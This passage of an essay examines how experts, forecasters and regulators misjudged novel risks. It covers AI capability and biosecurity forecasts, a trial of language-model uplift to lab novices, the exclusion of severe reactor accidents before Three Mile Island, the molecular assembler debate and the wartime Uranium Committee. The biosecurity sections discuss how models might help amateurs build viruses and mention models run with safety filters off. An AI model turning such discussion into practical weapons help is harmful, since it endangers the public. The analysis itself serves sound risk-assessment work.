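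The superforecasters closed about half the gap with the experts in nine months. By some measures they now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for AGI, if it comes this century, is 2047, while the experts' is 2050. Anchoring on old estimates does not seem to slow their updating more than anyone else's, and they can no longer be assumed to take the skeptical side on AI.

The forecasters may still be raising their forecasts too slowly. The panel also predicted the "time horizon" that the best model would reach by the end of 2026. This measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Here it means the length of the software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The experts' median forecast for December was 3.4 hours and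 the superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8, 18 days after the survey opened, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so more than four-fifths of the rise that the experts expected by December had already happened.

People who work on AI professionally can also underestimate its progress. A forecaster who now works at METR published predictions for 2026 on January 14, and a month later the ones about software engineering already felt "much too conservative" (Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026)). *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an August review of ten predictions about what AI would not do that year, lists one as apparently false already. That prediction, made with 80% confidence, was that no AI would play a video game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. A well-calibrated forecaster should miss one in five predictions at that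 confidence level, so a single miss is unremarkable.

A longer-range forecast has been less accurate. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, open questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar reward. AI agents at OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

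AI researchers have also moved their forecasts earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two large surveys a year apart. They add that wording the question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The surveys suggest that researchers really have changed their minds, but an oversight body should not rely on the exact year.

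### The virology test

The clearest case of doubters being wrong on a safety question involves the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot virology experiments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most thought this would not happen until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already had, at least five years earlier than most respondents had predicted.

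The test mattered because the experts had linked its result to the risk of an epidemic. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths, by accident or on purpose, was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. A committee that accepted both estimates in early 2025 would have learned by April that the risk was five times what it had assumed.

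Later forecasters did not react that way. When the institute surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after August 2025, with o3's result already public, their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the sample was different and the question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, but the absence of the fivefold increase is still hard to explain. Perhaps the first group had imagined that an AI able to pass the test would also be useful in a laboratory, and the second group, having used such models, no longer assumed so. Or perhaps people think less of a test once an AI has passed it. That second reaction would be a serious problem for any body that sets a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, written down in advance, that obliges someone to act when a system reaches it.

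Experts in the first survey also thought that two precautions together would lower the risk. They put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

### What happened when novices went into the lab

A tool's uplift is how much it raises a person's success at a task compared with working without it. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest trial of its kind to test whether models that pass virology tests can give amateurs uplift in the lab. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates,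 to two groups. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. Three core tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus not known to cause disease. The researchers gave participants goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

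Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Almost everyone had expected more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from the 77 people mentioned above before the results came out.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
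| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of the whole sample | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest on this question because they were cautious, although they still predicted three times as many successes with AI as there were. The differences between the groups could be due to chance, as there were only 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters.

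The table also shows that the virologists' main mistake was about beginners rather than AI. They badly overestimated how many beginners could do the work at all, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it once was for them. They thought models would raise the success rate by about a third, from 30% to 40%, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double, so by that measure the virologists were more skeptical about the technology. The superforecasters did better largely because they expected less of the novices.

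The trial found that AI helped people make some progress short of full success. In the group with models, 69% grew the cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning models made success less likely) to 2.6.

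### Why benchmarks and the laboratory disagreed

Benchmarks measure what a model can do when an expert has written the question, whereas the trial measured what a beginner could get done with the model. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may not notice the error. Test material is also tidier than real work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that the charts and images in existing benchmarks often come from scientific papers, so they may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of everyday lab work.

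Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. But two-fifths of them never uploaded an image, which a virologist would surely have done to get advice on sick-looking cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone handle a pipette may teach more than reading about it. As the weeks passed, the people with models came to think less of them, while the people without them grew more convinced that AI would have helped.

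Success also required completing a series of steps, and people tend to overestimate the odds of that when the series is long. Of the 77 people with access to models, 53 grew the cells, 12 assembled the DNA and 4 completed all three core tasks. A model can help a lot with the easiest step without changing how many people complete all of them.

Forecasters also had more evidence to use when predicting benchmark scores. New scores come out every few months, so forecasters can extrapolate from past results, and companies work to raise their scores. Nobody had run a trial like Active Site's before, and even its designers made poor predictions of how many people would succeed.

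Doubt about AI's practical effects is not always safe, because those effects have surprised people in both directions. The 421 enthusiasts in Epoch AI's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high that year, and it did. (A company's rating is a judgment, not a measurement of uplift, so this does not contradict the trial.) But they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

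Some skeptics took the trial as confirmation that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by doing the work. If so, better models would not help much. A reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), weakens that reading. The researchers went through the chat transcripts and lab notebooks for the DNA task. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials. But many of them had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

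Twelve people succeeded at the task, a success rate for the hands-on part of 21% when measured against 56, or 41% when measured against the 29 who chose correctly. The higher figure probably overstates how well novices in general would do, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Still, bad advice caused much of what looked like clumsiness, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. The newer models also better handle the kind of poorly written prompts that novices write.

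Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic lab skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. Their employer, SecureBio, works to prevent such misuse, and the argument rests on its scientists' laboratory experience. The cell-culture results give it some support, however. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet.

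### What the result can and cannot settle

The trial is weaker evidence against uplift than the headline figures suggest, because so few people succeeded in either group. Suppose that models really doubled the odds of completing the three tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they saw, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. It would therefore have found no significant difference 64% of the time. If models had no effect, it would have found none about 95% of the time. The absence of a significant difference thus favors "no effect" over "doubled odds" by only about 1.5 to 1. A committee member who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the chance of a doubling at about 40%. The evidence against a tripling is better, at about 3.5 to 1. (The group with models actually came out slightly behind, which counts for a little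 more.)

Even a much larger trial would have measured only the models of its time. The participants began with systems such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and the last sessions were on August 22, 2025. Hong and colleagues published their result in February 2026 and warned against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Later models give better advice, people are getting more practice at using them, and other companies build tools on top of them. Some limits of the trial would instead lead it to overstate the risk, since the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

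The Active Site trial also tested novices, the people furthest from being able to build a weapon. The post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will come first. The trial did not measure how much LLMs help a trained microbiologist, so its result does not support a skeptic's claims about one.

The forecasters who learned the result mostly responded sensibly. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a modest change that matched the modest evidence. They also said in advance that their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with models and 5% without.

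The forecasters' predictions for such a repeat are harder to defend. For a trial with 2026 models, their median forecast was 7% success, and the middle half of them answered between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Before the original trial, the same people had disagreed widely and mostly guessed too high. Afterward, their forecasts clustered just above its single noisy result. They may turn out to be right, but the transcripts suggest that the advice itself has improved a good deal, and Parry and colleagues point out that AI has been exceeding most forecasters' predictions on benchmarks.

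More trials would help, but they are slow. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies can apply to every model. He thinks this arrangement is tolerable only where a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights for anyone to download. He also wants companies to build those safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since the filters that now block dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

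## Dangers left off the agenda because they were judged impossible

Unlike forecasters in a tournament, an oversight body can avoid estimating an event's probability by deciding that the event is too unlikely to consider. This agenda exclusion can do more harm than a low estimate because it keeps the body from gathering evidence. If the body sees no reason to run tests, a member who would have updated perfectly on the results does no better than one anchored to an initial view.

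If nobody on the staff studies a danger because it was judged impossible, nobody reports anything alarming about it. The lack of evidence can then seem to confirm the judgment, and each year the subject looks more like a waste of time. American nuclear regulators treated the worst reactor accidents this way for most of the 1970s.

### Why reactor reviews left out the worst accidents

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975. Its officials had great faith in reactors' ability to generate electricity, but they doubted that a reactor could harm the public.

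The AEC's early studies gave them little reason for confidence. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The AEC polled experts and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, while admitting that nobody knew the real figure, according to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. (Wellock is the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, which took over the AEC's regulatory work.)

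A 1965 update raised the worst-case estimate to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown. A contractor with little operating data could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow up to two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The staff considered these estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

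Such a wide range was a good reason to keep studying meltdowns, but the AEC soon studied them less. In 1966, its advisers realized that the molten core of a large reactor might breach the containment building, the last barrier between the fuel and the public. The AEC responded by requiring more reliable emergency cooling and shifting its research from molten cores to tests of the cooling systems. An industry group said that research on extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". Better cooling was a sensible precaution, but the shift in research gave regulators less chance of learning what would happen if it failed.

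The AEC made the exclusion formal on December 1, 1971. The new National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of projects they approved, so the AEC proposed rules for discussing reactor accidents. *Request for Transmittal of Statement of Interim Policy* (Denton, 1980) quotes the main passage. The rules sorted accidents into nine classes. Class 8 covered the accidents that a plant's safety systems had to be able to handle, and Class 9 covered more severe chains of failures. Applicants could leave out Class 1 because it was trivial, and Class 9, whose consequences "could be severe", because it was so improbable.

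Commenters on the proposal pointed out that the AEC had given no analysis to support this claim about probability. The AEC did not answer them or make the rule final, but its staff followed it anyway, and so did the NRC's. In *Accident Considerations Under NEPA*, Denton told the NRC's commissioners in 1980 that the accident section of an environmental statement had for years taken about one day of one person's time. Outsiders kept asking for the analysis. In 1973, the AEC heard that the Environmental Protection Agency wanted it to justify calling Class 9 accidents incredible: "they should tell the world why they think so".

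Courts also upheld the exclusion. On December 26, 1978, a federal appeals court upheld permission to build a nuclear plant in Florida. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Hodder v. NRC* (1978), the judges said earlier cases had established that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission need not consider Class 9 accidents because they were so improbable.

One of the exceptions the staff made exposes a flaw in the rule, because it shows that low probability alone was not enough to end discussion of a danger. When a company applied to manufacture floating nuclear plants, the staff examined what would happen if a molten core fell into the water. They did this because the consequences might be worse at sea than on land, though they didn't think a meltdown was more likely there.

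### What the Reactor Safety Study found

The AEC eventually commissioned the missing analysis, largely as publicity to put the frightening 1957 and 1965 figures in perspective. It first planned to use a few staff members and about $200,000, but the staff were busy with license applications and made no progress. Even after the AEC brought in Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one commissioner, James Ramey, said he would oppose the work if it showed a single death. Ramey relented in May 1973, when Rasmussen, who had not yet done much of the detailed analysis, gave a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown that seriously harmed people's health.

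That analysis used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. Some branches end with a melted core. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one system to the faulty pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. With data on how often those parts and people fail, analysts can estimate the probability of a system failure that nobody has seen. They then combine these probabilities along each branch of the event tree.

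The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, some 50 times the one-in-a-million estimate that nuclear officials had repeated for years. Wellock writes that the result surprised even Rasmussen. The risk came mainly from apparently minor events, such as small leaks, human error and single faults that disabled several safety systems at once. A sudden rupture of the reactor vessel contributed very little.

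But the study also found that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant. The most likely number of deaths was less than one, and the chance of an accident that killed ten or more people was about 1 in 3 million per reactor per year. The 1971 rule may therefore have been right that the risk to the public was low, but for the wrong reason. This mattered in practice because operator training and evacuation plans are worth paying for if a meltdown is merely unlikely and people can limit the damage, but not if a meltdown is practically impossible.

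A review group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and that the study had greatly understated their margin of error. The NRC accepted that criticism in January 1979. The uncertain estimates were still an improvement on 1971, because other people could check the reasoning behind them and they gave regulators a reason to look at small leaks.

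### The accident at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Emergency cooling came on automatically, but the operators feared the system had too much water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was left uncovered and was severely damaged.

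Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need for Change* (1979), expected either no additional cancer deaths or too few to detect. It found that the main health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress. It estimated the cost at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the reactor could run again, but the reactor never did.

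The Kemeny Commission, known by the name of its chairman, John Kemeny, concluded that the *Reactor Safety Study* had made an accident like Three Mile Island foreseeable. American reactors had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years in total, so such an accident "should have been expected". The study's headline figure doesn't support so strong a claim, because a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor-year gives only about a 2% chance over 400 reactor-years. The commission was presumably counting a wider range of accidents that start with a small leak. Still, under the old estimate of one in a million, the chance of a core melt would have been 0.04%. If Three Mile Island counts as a core melt, it was about 50 times as likely under the study's estimate as under the old one.

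The commission that investigated Three Mile Island blamed the regulators' attitudes as well as the operators' mistakes. Nuclear plants had run for years with no evidence that they had hurt any member of the public, and the belief that they were safe enough "grew into a conviction". License applicants had to analyze what would happen if one system failed, but not if two failed independently at once, as happened in the accident. The NRC had not used the *Reactor Safety Study* systematically when it reviewed plant designs.

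The exclusion most clearly affected emergency planning. The NRC required a plan for only two miles around Three Mile Island. During the accident, officials considered evacuating people up to 20 miles away and had to draw up plans as they went. None of the communities within five miles had an emergency plan, and local officials had been apathetic when people tried to interest them in preparing one. The commission partly attributed this apathy to the NRC and the plant's owner, whose approach implied that accidents with effects beyond the two-mile zone were too unlikely to worry about.

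Regulators also lacked knowledge they needed in the crisis. During licensing, the owner and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would take weeks to reach a significant level in the containment building, even after a large pipe break. At Three Mile Island, enough built up within ten hours to burn or explode. NRC officials then wrongly concluded that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might soon explode, and for nearly three days they misunderstood the reactor's condition. The commission said the NRC's staff faced problems they had never analyzed. (OpenAI took a similar chance in its 2025 safety framework, which left the safeguards for its highest capability threshold undefined.) When the commission tried to work out what a full meltdown would have done, it reached "the limits of our engineering knowledge" of how molten fuel behaves. The AEC had diverted research from that subject more than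 a decade before.

The 1971 rule alone does not explain the accident. A longer environmental statement would not have fixed the valve or trained the operators. Regulators had studied one severe accident, the break of a huge cooling pipe, in great detail, and assumed that a plant able to survive it could survive anything smaller. The NRC had also looked at small leaks when it licensed the plant, but had not considered them with the combination of equipment failures and human errors that occurred.

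Engineers had given specific warnings. A similar valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, where operators also interfered with the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and no serious harm followed. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to give operators clear instructions, but it sent out no new ones. An NRC official warned of the same mistake in January 1978, but the NRC did not notify the plants. The regulators had evidence that could have corrected their judgment, but they were not looking for it.

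Afterward, the NRC's staff disagreed about whether the accident belonged to Class 9, a category that regulators had excluded for eight years but could not clearly define. A task force said that it did. Anderson (1979) disagreed in an internal memo, *Comments on Response to Board Question Concerning Class 9 Accidents*.

### How the NRC changed the rule in 1980

The NRC withdrew the 1971 rule in a policy it approved on May 15, 1980. Its first reason was that the rule had excluded discussion of the accidents that, according to the *Reactor Safety Study*, accounted for most of the risk. From then on, environmental statements had to cover accidents that could melt the core, give about equal attention to the probability of a release and the probability of its effects, and point out the major uncertainties.

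The commissioners weakened the change by announcing what they expected the new reviews to find, which gave reviewers less reason to look for a different answer. The policy said that the new reviews would probably reach conclusions similar to the old ones, and that plants with completed reviews would generally not need new ones. Commissioners Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford objected that these statements were inconsistent with an even-handed reappraisal of a position that had been wrong. The majority may still have been right about the likely result, since the *Reactor Safety Study* had also found that the risk to the public was small.

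Through most of the 1980s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to consider design changes that would make a severe accident less harmful, partly because it had already declared existing plants safe enough. A federal appeals court ruled against it in 1989, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* describes.

### The dispute over molecular assemblers

Molecular manufacturing means using machines to build objects atom by atom. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The central device would be a molecular assembler, which could position atoms and molecules for precisely defined reactions (Baum, 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*).

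A single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to put together 12 grams of carbon. Drexler therefore imagined assemblers that copied themselves, so that their number kept doubling. He also warned that runaway copies might consume the living world. Showing that assemblers were impossible would rule out both the benefits and the danger.

Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in a 2001 article that a machine could not build things atom by atom. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, he wrote, so the machine would need many tiny fingers to control them. He said this would take "magic fingers", because fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they handled would stick to them.

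Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. Living cells already make proteins without them, using molecular machines called ribosomes. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says that Smalley then accepted that an assembler could use something like an enzyme or a ribosome. But Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make things like steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his machines would hold reactive molecules in place mechanically, without enzymes or water. Smalley doubted that anyone could control reactions that way.

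Neither Drexler nor Smalley settled the question. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build complicated molecules, but not that a dry machine could build almost anything. Smalley found serious difficulties but didn't prove such a machine impossible. The New Atlantis (2004) went further in Drexler's favor, arguing that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him.

The dispute mattered to the US government, which was spending heavily on nanotechnology, the engineering of very small structures. Smalley was one of the program's best-known supporters. Most of the work was on new materials, chemistry and electronics, but in The New Atlantis's view, politicians believed they were paying for Drexler's vision.

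The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act gave the program a legal basis and authorized about $3.7 billion over four years. President George W. Bush signed it on December 3, 2003, two days after *Chemical & Engineering News* published the final exchange between Drexler and Smalley. In the act, Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for a one-time study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could work as a manufacturing method. In self-assembly, molecules come together by themselves, as they do in a growing crystal, whereas Drexler's machines would put them in place. Read literally, the request let the council avoid his proposal altogether. But Congress also asked for a study of responsible development that was to include self-replicating machines, so it had not left the danger off the agenda.

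The council's 2006 review, *A Matter of Size*, considered Drexler's ideas. It concluded that people could calculate how such systems might perform in theory but could not reliably predict the speeds, error rates or efficiency that real ones would reach. It favored funding researchers who could test the theory with experiments. Where others had argued over whether assemblers were possible, the panel asked what evidence would help, which the AEC had failed to do for Class 9 accidents.

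In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty and disease and clean up the environment. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler in the 20 years since. Smalley's doubts have held up better than Kurzweil's forecast, and a government that did little to prepare for runaway assemblers has so far lost nothing by it.

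But this doesn't fully vindicate Smalley. A technology that needs years of research may fail to arrive because skeptics discouraged people from funding it, whereas a reactor can melt down whether or not regulators believe it can. Kurzweil warned that denying both the promise and the danger would misdirect research. If assemblers are possible after all, the doubt may have deprived people of large benefits.

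### What regulators could have known beforehand

Some of the differences between the two cases were visible even without hindsight. The most important was that the reactors already existed. By 1979, 72 were operating in the United States, each full of radioactive material, and the only question was how often their safety systems would fail. An assembler would have had to pass through many stages of development, most of which would have given some warning. An oversight body can more safely postpone work on a danger that depends on several future inventions than on one that a few stuck valves could cause in existing equipment.

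The reasons also differed in quality. Smalley published an argument, and Drexler could attack it. The AEC gave no figures to support its rule and withheld its most worrying study. Committee members can notice when nobody has shown them why an event is impossible, even if they don't know whether it is.

Reactors were also producing near misses, such as the nine times relief valves stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants before Three Mile Island. Assemblers had no such record because none existed. These tests are easier to identify in hindsight, and they would give the wrong answer in some cases. A danger that arrives suddenly, with no near misses, would look harmless under the last test.

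Continuing to study Class 9 accidents would have cost little. The NRC's staff estimated in 1980 that the first environmental statement to cover them would take one person four months, and later ones a month or two each. Covering all 92 plants then under construction would have taken 8 to 16 person-years. The *Reactor Safety Study* was far more ambitious, taking 70 person-years and costing about $4 million. That is about 0.4% of the lowest estimate of what the Three Mile Island accident cost, so the study would have paid for itself if it had reduced the chance of one such accident by about 0.4 percentage points.

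Suppose two specialists had followed molecular manufacturing research full time and reported every year on whether anyone was getting close to a machine that could copy itself. At $300,000 each, they would have cost $600,000 a year, or less than a tenth of 1% of what the 2003 act authorized. An oversight body can't do this for every strange idea, and 100 such inquiries would cost $60 million a year. But most ideas would need much less than two full-time specialists, and the body could drop those that showed no progress.

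Money was probably not the main obstacle in the nuclear case. Ramey worried about what a study would find, and the Kemeny Commission reported that regulators neglected emergency planning partly because they did not want to raise public concern about nuclear power. The sponsors of one inquiry wanted it for publicity, but it overturned the one-in-a-million figure because its analysts had to work through the failures one by one. They warned about small leaks more than four years before Three Mile Island, but the NRC kept concentrating on large ones.

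## Two wartime committees: the atomic bomb and the V-2 rocket

A committee may fail to act on a danger on its agenda because the warnings never reach its members or because the members reject them. Two Second World War committees handled warnings very differently. In the usual account, the chairman of the American Uranium Committee locked a British report on the atomic bomb in his safe and told nobody on his committee. Two years later, ministers in London heard that Germany was building an enormous rocket. Winston Churchill's scientific adviser told them it was probably a hoax, and they listened to him but still sent bombers.

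The Uranium Committee's job was to help the United States get a weapon, so its slowness was not a failure of safety regulation. Its supporters feared a German bomb, and their main answer was to build one first. But the committee's members had to decide how much to believe a few scientists who made extraordinary claims about a new technology, and any oversight body may face the same problem.

### Ten percent and $6,000

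In January 1939, physicists in America learned that German chemists had split the uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released neutrons that split more nuclei, the resulting chain reaction could release a vast amount of energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists to keep any such result from the Germans, and he asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to raise this with Enrico Fermi. According to Szilard's recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, Fermi answered "Nuts". He saw only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

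Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. By the expected-harm rule, Szilard had the stronger argument even on Fermi's own figure, because secrecy would have delayed some of the physicists' publications, while a German bomb might have decided the war.

President Roosevelt created the Uranium Committee that October, after the economist Alexander Sachs brought him a letter in which Albert Einstein warned of "extremely powerful bombs". Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, took the chair, and an Army officer and a Navy officer made up the rest. Szilard attended the first meeting, on October 21, 1939, with two other Hungarian physicists, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller. When the subject of money came up, the Army's man, Colonel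 Keith Adamson, told them that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Wigner answered that he had always thought weapons were what made the Army so expensive, and that perhaps someone should cut its budget. Adamson said they could have their money. (Szilard recorded all this some 20 years later, and he and his friends come out of it well.)

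Briggs allocated $6,000 in February 1940. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States had run an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium since June 1939.

The committee met again in April. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's 1945 account of the project, says that those present generally wanted to push the work harder but recommended nothing definite. They were waiting for researchers at Columbia University to measure how many neutrons carbon absorbs, which would show whether graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. It was sensible to wait a few weeks for this result, which came in May and was encouraging. In June a group of physicists advised the committee to seek about $140,000. Columbia signed a contract for $40,000 in November.

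Szilard recalled that Briggs opened what was apparently the same June meeting by announcing that he would dissolve the group when the meeting ended. His reason was that if the government spent half a million dollars and a chain reaction turned out to be impossible, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad if the advice had come from people who were not American citizens of long standing. Neither Szilard nor Fermi was a citizen.

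The engineer Vannevar Bush took over responsibility for the committee that month, as head of the new National Defense Research Committee. He added five scientists and removed the two officers. He also kept foreign-born scientists off the committee in deference to the Army and Navy, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. This excluded the people who had started the project, although Smyth notes that one member, with Briggs's permission, often consulted Wigner and Teller.

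By November 1941, the government had approved 16 uranium projects totaling about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

### What Briggs asked for in 1941

Ernest Lawrence, who ran the leading American nuclear physics laboratory, at Berkeley, had lost patience by early 1941. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), the physicist Karl Compton passed Lawrence's views on to Bush and warned that Briggs was moving too slowly, and Bush then asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. Smyth writes that Briggs himself had asked Bush for an impartial review, and both accounts may be true.

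Karl's brother Arthur Compton led the review for the National Academy of Sciences and submitted it on May 17. He and his colleagues called for a much stronger effort over the next six months, which they said was "in accord with the view urged by Dr. Briggs". They added that every member of the Uranium Committee considered the work highly important. Briggs then spoke in favor of the work in person before Bush's research committee, which approved $267,000 in July.

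A chairman who thought the whole subject was a fantasy is unlikely to have done that. Some of the praise may have been politeness, since the reviewers had met with Briggs's committee and ended by congratulating it on its progress. But politeness didn't require them to credit him with their main recommendation.

The review does fit one part of the case against Briggs. The reviewers put the most urgency on getting a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, which promised power for ships and perhaps a new explosive element, later named plutonium. They wanted work on separating uranium-235, the rare form that fissions most easily, to continue less urgently. Briggs could therefore have pressed for more uranium research while expecting little from a uranium bomb.

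The reviewers also lacked the most important idea. British scientists had worked out that fast neutrons could set off an explosion in a small lump of uranium-235, but the reviewers discussed bombs only in terms of slow neutrons, which might blow the metal apart before it released much energy. Compton and his colleagues knew that some British experts expected quicker results than they did, but apparently did not know why. They also wrote that it was "vital" for researchers to hear of one another's progress, a complaint about hoarded information made three months before anyone described Briggs's safe.

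Their review disappointed Bush, who wanted to know whether uranium would matter in the coming war. They could not promise a bomb before 1945. A second review in July, from an engineering standpoint, gave no earlier date.

The project got Bush's attention within days, when he and his deputy, James Conant, received a draft report from a British committee code-named MAUD, set up in 1940 to study a nuclear weapon. Its members estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that an existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it might be ready in about two years.

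The disappointing reviewers were right about the date. The first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, about two years later than MAUD's scientists had hoped. This comparison is a little unfair to the British, because the Americans did not begin large-scale construction until more than a year after the report. Bush could not have known in 1941 which date to trust. The MAUD report persuaded him because it explained how a bomb would work, how much material it needed and how to produce that material. A committee that finds a claim hard to believe could ask for the same details.

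### The report in the safe

Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working on radar in Britain, flew to the United States in August 1941. A British colleague had asked him to find out why the Americans had not responded to the MAUD findings. He visited Briggs and was appalled. The Nuclear Museum's *The S-1 Committee* (2017) quotes him describing Briggs as an "inarticulate and unimpressive man" who had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee.

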